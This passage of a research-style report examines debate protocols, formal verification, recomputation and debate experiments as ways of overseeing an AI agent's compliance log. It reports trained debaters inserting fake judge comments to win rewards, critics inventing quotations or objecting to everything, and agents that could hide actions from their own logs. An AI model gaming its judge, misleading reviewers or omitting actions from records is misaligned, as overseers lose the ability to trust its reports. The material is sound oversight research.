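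The main theorem of that version contained an error that came from this definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found it and fixed it, and they are co-authors of the version of July 2026. The corrected condition is called *ρ-stability*:

P(the verdict is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε, whenever P(answer *i* is wrong) ≤ ε for every sub-claim *i*

The old definition required each answer to be nearly certain to be right whatever the earlier answers were, so errors could hardly cluster. The new definition limits only how often each answer is wrong overall, so the errors may all occur together or never overlap.

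Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ρ is the same quantity as the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues' sampling protocol relies on. The compliance claim has a ρ of 1,000, so it is among the arguments that prover-estimator debate handles worst.

### What the theorem guarantees

The two guarantees are again called completeness and soundness, but here they concern the defender's average score rather than the chance that a judge accepts a claim.

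*Completeness* applies when the defender can correctly answer every sub-claim it raises and its way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable. An honest defender then has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the critic does. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, which cancels the factor by which a critic can shrink its errors at each split. With three splits and ρ at 4, as in the example about published papers, the minimum expected score is 1/256 of a point, on a scale where the last round is worth up to one point. For the log, which is split into ten parts three times, the minimum is 1/10,000.

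*Soundness* covers every defender, including one that obfuscates. For each defender there is some critic that holds the defender's score, averaged over all the questions, below this limit:

P(the defender's answer is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

The margin η can be as small as desired if the critic is large enough, so a defender that always lies scores almost nothing. A defender that always tells the truth and has stable arguments scores higher, at 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

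The critic in this guarantee needs only "comparable" computing power to the defender's, meaning that its size grows moderately with the length of the question, but the constant factor can be large. In the corrected proof, the bound on the critic's size includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts the defender splits each claim into. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

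The critic is also fitted to one defender. The proof constructs it by repeatedly finding questions on which that defender could tell the critic's probabilities from the truth, and adjusting the probabilities until none remain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a good critic of limited size exists, but ordinary training would have to find it another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the critic several times for every update to the defender, so that the defender always faces a critic adapted to its current behaviour.

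If training gets close enough to the point where neither side can improve, the defender answers most questions correctly. For example, if the defender can answer its own sub-claims on 99.9% of questions, and its arguments are stable on 99.9%, the theorem limits its errors to just under 0.5% of questions. The training requirement is strict, since with ρ at 4 and three splits, training must leave neither side able to gain more than about four millionths of a point by changing its strategy.

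The theorem bounds the average error over questions, which is not enough for a company that wants to certify one log. If only one log in 1,000 leaks, a defender could call every leaking log clean and stay well within an error rate of 0.5%. For the same class of stable problems, the protocol of Li and colleagues restores a guarantee for each question.

### Stability and safety

A defender with only unstable arguments cannot count on a good score, even if it is telling the truth. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a lying defender gains nothing from an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety and say it is unavoidable because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. For the company, this means the protocol may fail to endorse a clean log, but it should not, on average, reward a defender for endorsing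 a leaking one.

A refusal is still a problem if it happens most of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving worked on the protocol, has published a list of open problems. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* predicts that most real computations will have at least one unstable point. For example, a model might start by interpreting a vague question, and a mistake there would spoil everything that followed, however much evidence it then collected. In the company's case, one such point is the decision about what counts as customer data.

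The 2025 version proposed creating stability by voting. For every question a person would have to answer, the defender finds several independent pieces of evidence and accepts the answer that most of them support. If each entry had eleven pieces of evidence, and each piece was usually right independently of the others, the majority would rarely be wrong, as with several reviewers per entry.

This makes safety depend on the evidence being independent. Suppose the evidence that the file at step 612 was harmless is its name, the agent's note about it, a support ticket the agent wrote and eight other documents based on that ticket. All eleven agree because they all come from the agent. The debate may correctly establish that most of the evidence supports "harmless" and still give the wrong answer about the file. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cautioned that asking people more questions of the same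 kind cannot confirm independence, which requires outside knowledge of how the evidence arose. AISI adds that human biases tend to be shared across judges and to persist over time, so a larger panel of reviewers may not supply independent evidence either.

The corrected version drops the voting construction. Under its new definition, voting would not help with the log, because the critic may now let errors coincide and can make six of the eleven pieces of evidence about one entry fail together. Calculating from that definition gives a ρ for the log of 1,000 without voting and about 1,830 with eleven votes per entry. An honest defender can still succeed with a single argument that is stable to begin with, but the corrected paper offers no general method for finding one.

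### Barnes's criticism

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Beth Barnes, who had run the 2020 experiments with Christiano, replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The 2026 version has the same title, although the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

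Irving agreed with her assessment and said the team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that would reveal obfuscation. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

Jacob Pfau, who wrote the debate safety case sketch with Irving and others, asked Barnes for her reasons. He suggested she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case he thought the result should still be significant news to most people who know about the problem. Alternatively, he suggested, she might think a proof that a small critic exists is too weak to matter in practice.

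Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated stops liars from winning, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. In her reading, the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

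The 2026 correction changes the details of that last objection. It allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so the condition no longer excludes such arguments outright. But the honest defender's guaranteed score falls so quickly as ρ rises that a long argument with many essential steps provides almost no training signal. Barnes was right on the main point, and the corrected paper concedes that it cannot separate true from false unstable arguments. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved strengthens her case. No set of rules can handle unstable arguments efficiently as long as the protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking questions.

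Pfau's reply is also still partly right. "Reject anything that might be obfuscated" is not yet a procedure, because somebody has to decide which arguments might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate turns it into a scoring rule under which a critic can avoid losing without finding the flaw. In the older form of debate, obfuscation was a winning strategy, and training could have taught it. Only experiments can show whether training finds the critic that the theorem guarantees, so Pfau's second guess about Barnes's doubts remains a reasonable worry, whether or not Barnes shared it.

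Barnes thinks debate might still succeed if obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thinks her debaters in 2020 might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by having models debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge.

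She also hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know where any flaw was. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so their failure to object is some evidence that it is. The lower bound doesn't rule out such a protocol, because it assumes that debaters have no such shortcuts and learn about each statement only by asking.

A reader of the same post asked what happens if the defender knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as copies of one model, and that a critic who could also read the defender's reasoning should be hard to deceive. The guarantee fails against a stronger or very different defender. The company would therefore want a critic as similar to the defender as possible to guard against flaws only the defender knows about, but one from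 another developer to avoid shared blind spots.

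## Rules written as code and rules that need a human judge

A critic's blind spots matter only when the verdict depends on a critic. If people can write a rule as a program or a formula, they may be able to check compliance without a second model, and some methods for doing so give much stronger assurance than a debate. The company can write only parts of its customer data rule this way.

### Rules that a program can check

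*Formal verification* proves that software has some property on every possible input. Somebody writes a specification, which states what the software must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. A person or an AI system then proves that every run in the model meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms each step. Nobody has to read the proof, so it can be very long. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal in *AlphaProof Code*. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only the about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that the proof relies on.

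Errors in those trusted lines can make a valid proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a formal description of the database software Etcd. Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The checking software can also have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in how it handled text. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid, and a later version fixes it.

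A *succinct proof* certifies that a stated program, run on a stated input, produced a stated output. Whoever runs the program also produces a short cryptographic proof, which anyone can check far faster than they could repeat the run. Chen and colleagues note that such proofs are already widely used in practice. With one, an outside auditor could confirm that a checking program had processed all 1,000 entries of the company's log. The proof does not show that the program expresses the right rule or that the log is accurate. It also may not keep the log secret. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* points out that systems designed for short proofs offer no privacy by default.

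Succinct proofs also depend on the code around them. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports a flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system that produces such proofs for ordinary programs. The library didn't fully check a value it accepted from the prover, so a dishonest prover could fake the result of a common cryptographic test. OpenVM's proving system was sound, and only programs that used the library were at risk until the developers fixed it. Formal verification can reduce this risk, but it also relies on assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation lists four behind the machine-checked proofs about SP1, a similar system, and warns that a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on.

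*Recomputation* is the simplest of these methods. When the agent produces an output, the company records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the output changes. An inspector later picks some outputs at random, reruns the same model on the recorded inputs, and compares the fingerprints. A match certifies that this model and this input produced this output. If 300 random checks all match, the inspector can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the recorded outputs are false, regardless of how many outputs were recorded. If 10,000 checks all match, the limit falls to 0.03%.

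Recomputation works only if a rerun reproduces the original exactly, so the company has to control every source of randomness, including small rounding differences between machines. A rerun can't reveal work that the company never recorded. A match also doesn't show that the output was allowed, because if the agent leaked a spreadsheet, an exact rerun would produce the same leak.

### What the October 2026 proofs establish

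Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines that took experts years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic completed the project with the firm Theorem in a few weeks.

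The project started from fuzz tests, in which a small program feeds a library large numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether any of them cause a crash. A fuzz test that finds no crash leaves programmers in the same position as a critic's silence leaves the company, because the crash may lie in an input that nobody tried. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property that Claude proved for 239 test programs:

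For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. Testing every input under 64 MB to confirm that it holds is impossible, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The guarantee covers only what the test programs do. It does not establish that the libraries are secure as a whole, because a library may contain functions that no test program calls. It also assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget, and a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design. The 123 libraries are only the successes. Claude had to patch some of them first, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove.

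Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library. Leip reports a proof for the x86 processors found in most servers, where a simple program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts. The proof covers every run of one program, but it assumes a particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, which a reader who saw only the word "verified" would probably not expect.

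If the company's agent used one of these libraries to open email attachments, the proof could rule out a malicious attachment that crashes the test program. It would not rule out a leak, since a program can email the customer database to a stranger and still exit normally.

### Network addresses and customer data

The company could adopt an exact rule about where the agent may send things:

For every connection *c* that the agent opens, destination(*c*) is on the approved list *L*.

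A few lines of code can test all 1,000 entries against the list in less than a second. Every step must still comply, which made certification so much work when people had to judge the entries, but that hardly matters when code does the checking. The company could also route all the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks any address not on the list. If somebody formally verified the gateway's code, the rule would hold for future logs too, within the assumptions of the proof.

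But the rule about addresses and the rule about customer data forbid different things. If the agent emails clients' phone numbers to a supplier on the approved list, it follows the address rule but breaks the customer data rule. Asking an unlisted carrier about delivery times breaks only the address rule. A program could search outgoing messages for names and phone numbers from the database, but it would miss a complaint that the agent had paraphrased without including either.

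The exact rule is still useful because it reduces how much people have to judge. The gateway's records would let reviewers skip every step that contacted nothing outside the company. If that left 50 of the 1,000 entries, a person could read them in an afternoon, and the company would not need a debate. With a million entries and the same proportions, 50,000 would remain, and a debate might save effort. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a similar approach for software, where proofs eliminate entire classes of bugs and reviewers concentrate on the parts without proofs.

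Some rules, such as "do not mislead the customer", have no part that can be stated exactly. The agent might write that a refund is on its way when it has only opened a ticket, or describe a contract in three true sentences but leave out the cancellation deadline. Whether these messages mislead depends on what an ordinary customer would conclude from them, and nobody can write that as a formula. At best, a debate verdict can match what careful people would say after reading the whole record.

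Even that standard doesn't settle whether the customer was misled. The log contains what the agent wrote and perhaps what the customer replied, but not what the customer believed. If several customers later said they had expected a refund within days, that would be better evidence than any debate verdict on the wording.

### Actions missing from the record

Even a debate that always matched a complete human review would cover only what is in the log. Showing that no entry is a violation proves that the agent committed no violation only if every relevant action has an entry. A critic can sometimes find indirect evidence that an entry is missing, such as a reply to an unlogged email. If an omission leaves no trace, neither debater will have evidence of it.

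It matters who writes the log, because an agent that keeps its own log can hide an upload by not recording it. The company could store each entry with a hash of the previous one, so that deleting step 612 later would break the chain. This protects existing entries, but it can't reveal an action the agent never recorded.

A second record that the agent does not control is more useful. For example, the company could fit an optical splitter, which has no electronics, to the cable that leaves its building. The splitter sends a copy of all outgoing traffic to a separate computer, which stores a hash of each file. An ordinary program then checks these hashes against the log. Any hash without a log entry reveals an action that the agent did not record, and nobody has to make a judgement to find it.

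The comparison covers only traffic on that cable. It misses data sent over a laptop's mobile connection and any agent output that an employee copies down from a screen. If the agent encrypts a file before sending it, the second computer can confirm that something was sent and how large it was, but nobody can tell from the copy whether it contained customer data.

Formal verification can also help here, because "the software writes a log entry before it sends anything" is an exact property that somebody could prove. But a proof like Leip's covers only one program and assumes that nothing outside interferes with it. Another program on the same machine could send the file without making an entry, so the company would need to know that the agent can't start such a program.

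Recomputation has the same gap on a larger scale. If a data centre's operator hands over accurate records for 10,000 machines and leaves out another 1,000, every rerun will match the records. To rule out a hidden training run, an inspector has to count the machines or measure something they all use, such as electricity.

### When the rule misses its purpose

Read literally, the company's rule "No step may send customer data outside the company" forbids the agent to email a customer her own invoice, because the customer is outside the company. An agent that handles customer accounts would routinely break the rule. Anyone at the company would say the rule isn't meant to forbid that, but a program applies the rule as written.

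Suppose the company adds an exception that lets the agent send a customer's data to that customer's registered address. At step 200, the agent changes an account's registered address at an impostor's request. At step 201, it sends the account history to the new address. Both steps obey the amended rule, so a proof that every step satisfied it would be correct even though the impostor now has the customer's data. Programmers would call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

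AI can now write specifications as well as proofs, which makes such mistakes easier to overlook. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. A theorem with an impossible premise is always true, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

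The company could make the same mistake if it asked a model to turn its rule into code. If the code defined customer data as the contents of a field called "client_id", and the database called that field "customer_no", no step could violate the coded rule, and every log would pass with a valid proof. Planting a few obvious violations in a test log would expose this error because the code would fail to reject them. Such tests find only the gaps somebody thinks of. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug, so the model that writes the proof shouldn't be free to change the rule.

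A human judge can consider a rule's purpose. In a debate, the company could ask reviewers whether the person who wrote the rule would have objected to what the agent did at steps 200 and 201, and most would probably say yes. But reviewers may disagree about the purpose, and each of them has to see both steps to notice the problem. People also sometimes enforce the literal text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

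When an exact rule is written as code, people do most of the judging before the agent does anything. They can argue for days over whether a page of code expresses what the company wants, and then apply it to every log. Debate is well suited to that question, because the critic can support an objection with a single example of a leak that the code would permit. With a rule like "do not mislead the customer", people have to judge every case.

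### Judges who share a mistake

Asking more people helps only if most of them would answer correctly. Suppose the company's privacy policy counts an order number with a delivery date as customer data, but 60% of reviewers think such a pair is harmless. A single reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of eleven independent reviewers 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Larger panels are also more consistent, so an observer who judged them by their consistency would trust them more.

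The theorems treat the human answer as the truth. Suppose both debaters know that step 612 broke the policy, but also know that reviewers would pass it. The honest defender has to predict what people would answer, so it records "clean", and a critic that names the step loses. Training would therefore teach a capable critic to keep quiet about exactly those violations that people fail to recognise, and its silence would be correct under the theorems.

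This is the problem of flawed oracles, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open. The company does not know which questions people get wrong, but a debater may have learned them over thousands of debates. Outside data can be wrong too. If an out-of-date directory lists a former supplier as part of the company, every debate that uses it will treat emails to that supplier as internal.

Work from 2026 offers a partial answer. For robust computations, a short calculation extends the sampling method of Chen and colleagues to judges who make mistakes. Suppose the result stays right if up to 10% of the answers are wrong, and people are wrong on 4% of the questions, in any pattern. The result is then safe as long as the prover lies on less than 6% of them. To reach the same level of confidence, the judge has to check 34 random answers instead of 20. The method requires knowing how common the human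 mistakes are, but not where they are. It can't help with the compliance claim, which tolerates no wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the question, which should help when the wording causes the error. People who don't know the policy will answer "Does this entry contain an order number together with a delivery date?" better than "Is this customer data?" Rephrasing moves the rule closer to code, but it works only for mistakes the company has already discovered. It doesn't help when reviewers understand the question but lack the knowledge to answer it, for example because they don't realise that a postcode and a date of birth are often enough to identify someone.

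Letting the debaters explain their answers might correct such misunderstandings, since a critic could show the reviewer how the postcode leads to a name. But the debaters would then control how the reviewer sees the evidence, and Holland and colleagues note that how true evidence is framed can affect how people interpret it. More generally, a debater's messages can convey other things even when the verdict is correct.

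To find mistakes its reviewers share, the company needs answers from a different kind of reviewer. It could have a privacy lawyer work slowly through 300 randomly chosen entries and compare the results with the reviewers' answers. If they agreed every time, the company could be 95% sure that the lawyer and the reviewers disagree about fewer than 1% of such entries. That figure applies to typical entries, but an agent that had learned what reviewers overlook would choose its leaks from the remaining 1%. The lawyer might also share some of the reviewers' mistakes.

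## How often debates reach the right verdict in experiments

The theorems assume a judge who checks the disputed point correctly. Experiments measure how often real judges are right, mostly using questions whose answers the researchers already know. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with the judge's accuracy alone or after *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

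### Debates about a hidden text

Julian Michael and colleagues ran one of the first successful trials, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). People debated questions about long stories in front of human judges, who had not read the stories and relied on the passages the debaters revealed. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which they heard from only one adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result in 2024 with language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains part of the difference. In the trials with people, many of the judges' errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

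This advantage depends on the judge not having the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of equal or lower ability as judges. When judges could not see the text, they did better with a debate than by guessing unaided, but they did better still by simply reading the text. In tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where judges and debaters had the same information, debate gave judges a small advantage or none.

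The company's case resembles the experiments with a hidden text if the difficulty is finding the right log entry, because the reviewer has not read the 1,000 steps and the critic can quote step 612. If the difficulty is instead deciding whether a paraphrased complaint is customer data, the weaker results on reasoning tasks are a better guide.

Beating consultancy is also a low bar in these studies, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that an AI judge in earlier work had believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Even if such a judge never rejected correct advice, it would reject only a fifth of the wrong advice and reach the right verdict 60% of the time.

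Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge accepted wrong answers much less often, which raised the detection rate, and right answers slightly less often, which raised the false-alarm rate.

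### Larger gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how a judge's success changes as the debaters become more capable than the judge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten games in eleven. Each model had a rating for general ability, based on how often people preferred its answers to other models', and separate ratings as a debater and as a judge.

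On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. One would expect this if both debaters improve together and pull the judge in opposite directions. On another set of questions, ability made little difference to performance in either role.

From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap. The estimate allows for supervision in stages, where each model oversees a slightly stronger one and every stage must succeed. Their estimates for the other three games were much lower, at 13.5% for finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4% for containing an AI in a simulated escape. But a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time in debate, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's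 estimated advantage over a coin toss is therefore only 1.7 percentage points, which is too small to justify certifying a log.

The estimate comes from lines fitted to the results of particular models, not from measuring any one debate. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. If they cooperated to deceive the judge, they might succeed with a smaller gap in ability.

### When a critic adds something

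A general ability rating may matter less than whether the critic can spot errors the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this with a protocol much like a system of flags. The defender solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, the critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. All three see the whole problem.

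The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy, where the defender could choose its own answer.

| Defender and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
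|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge simpler instructions, so its size depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

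In the three pairings that improved, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right ones as before. If we treat wrong solutions as violations, debate raised the detection rate by that amount with little change in false alarms. This is the best evidence so far that a critic can usefully flag suspected violations when the judge can see everything.

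The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of verdicts with such checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge check less, much as a company's reviewer might stop reading entries once a critic model is reading them. But both requirements for the critic to help failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

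Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings that improved, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. One message is also enough in the theorem where the critic names a wrong step, but there the judge only has to check that step.

When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing errors, especially on the puzzles. A critic can therefore be highly accurate overall but catch only a modest share of the wrong solutions. Across the pairings, the models judged solutions with 76% to 91% accuracy. If a critic is 91% accurate, 26% of the solutions are wrong, and all its mistakes are missed errors, it catches only 17 of every 26 wrong solutions, or 65%.

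These rates are only as accurate as the answer key. The team's follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), reports that machine-made labels in other datasets were often wrong and that the team abandoned several of those datasets. If a company labelled its test logs with a model that overlooked paraphrased complaints, it would count a critic's correct flags on those complaints as false alarms.

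Giving the judge a limited ability to check facts does not always help either. In a small experiment, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about fictional countries, three times each, before a judge that had not read the descriptions of those countries. When the judge was a third copy of the same model, it sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of the 318 debates. That rate rose to 9.4% when the judge could ask a fact-checking model two yes-or-no questions, and was 5.3% with five questions. It was zero with 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates. A much smaller judge sided with the dishonest debater in 18.6% of debates with no questions and 26.1% with two.

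Sometimes the fact-checker wrongly contradicted a true statement by the honest debater. In other cases the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument. In the theorems, a single question can be enough because the rules narrow the dispute until one answer settles it. In this experiment the judge chose its own questions, and a correct answer to a badly chosen question could mislead it.

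### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start with an opinion. They collected 507 judgements from non-experts recruited online, on little-known topics in science and technology such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Every participant chose between two specific statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words.

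After a debate, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The increase with debate was statistically significant, and debate corrected some misconceptions, but it did not make these judges reliable. They gave 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found that combining individual judgements by majority vote helped somewhat, with group accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the case after the debate brought no further gain. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

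The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows how often they chose the right statement when the researchers had not given them any belief beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

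Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models were already fairly accurate without debate, so debate had less to correct than it did with people. But debate lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the table to no better than chance, which is a serious problem for any plan to use a small, trusted model as the judge.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Both were still usually wrong after the debate, even though one side had argued for the truth. These beliefs came from a prompt, so debate may affect a reviewer's real misconceptions differently.

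Adding AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the panel had three members or seven. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the case in panels of three, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. A company using several AI judges would do better to take independent votes than to make copies of one model reach a consensus.

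### Training the debaters

Debate is mainly a proposed training method, but the debaters in the experiments described so far were people or models only following instructions. An early attempt at training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained a language model to win debates against copies of itself about hidden texts. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no comparable gain.

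The largest test came two years later from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The defender solved a problem, the critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and the defender's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The critic received the remaining share. Training updated a single model that played both defender and critic, and left the judge unchanged.

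When trained alone against the same judge for comparison, the defender learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the right answers for much longer, and the defender's accuracy held near its peak.

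The defender's peak accuracy on new problems rose only slightly, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. These percentages don't measure how often the judge reached the right verdict. Debate can produce a better defender, but even the best one trained by debate got about a quarter of its answers wrong.

The change in the critic's behavior matters more for interpreting its flags. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. It learned to point out skipped steps, which sometimes mattered, but also to quibble about the problem's wording.

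The scoring explains this behaviour, because a critic that concedes gives up its chance of winning votes, while one that objects to a correct solution may still persuade the judge a few times out of eight. If a deployed critic objected to nearly every log, its detection and false-alarm rates would both be close to 100%, and the company would learn almost nothing from a flag. Training would have to penalise baseless objections to make the critic's silence informative.

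Without a limit on length, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict it. They point to a concurrent project with Qwen models in which the defender's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques.

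A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the team prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the defender reply made the judge more reliable and the defender more accurate, although the defender also began writing in capital letters and making accusations. In the company's case, a simple program could at least catch invented quotations by comparing every quotation with the log.

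Kenton and colleagues then used the true answers to test the critic's abilities. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained only to do that, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise a violation well before it can persuade a judge of it. If the critic only needs to flag suspected violations, it may be better to train it directly on logs with known violations and have a person read the entries it flags.

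It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by generating many answers and selecting the most successful. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model acting as judge scored the resulting debates. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but selecting the strongest critiques as well brought no significant further gain.

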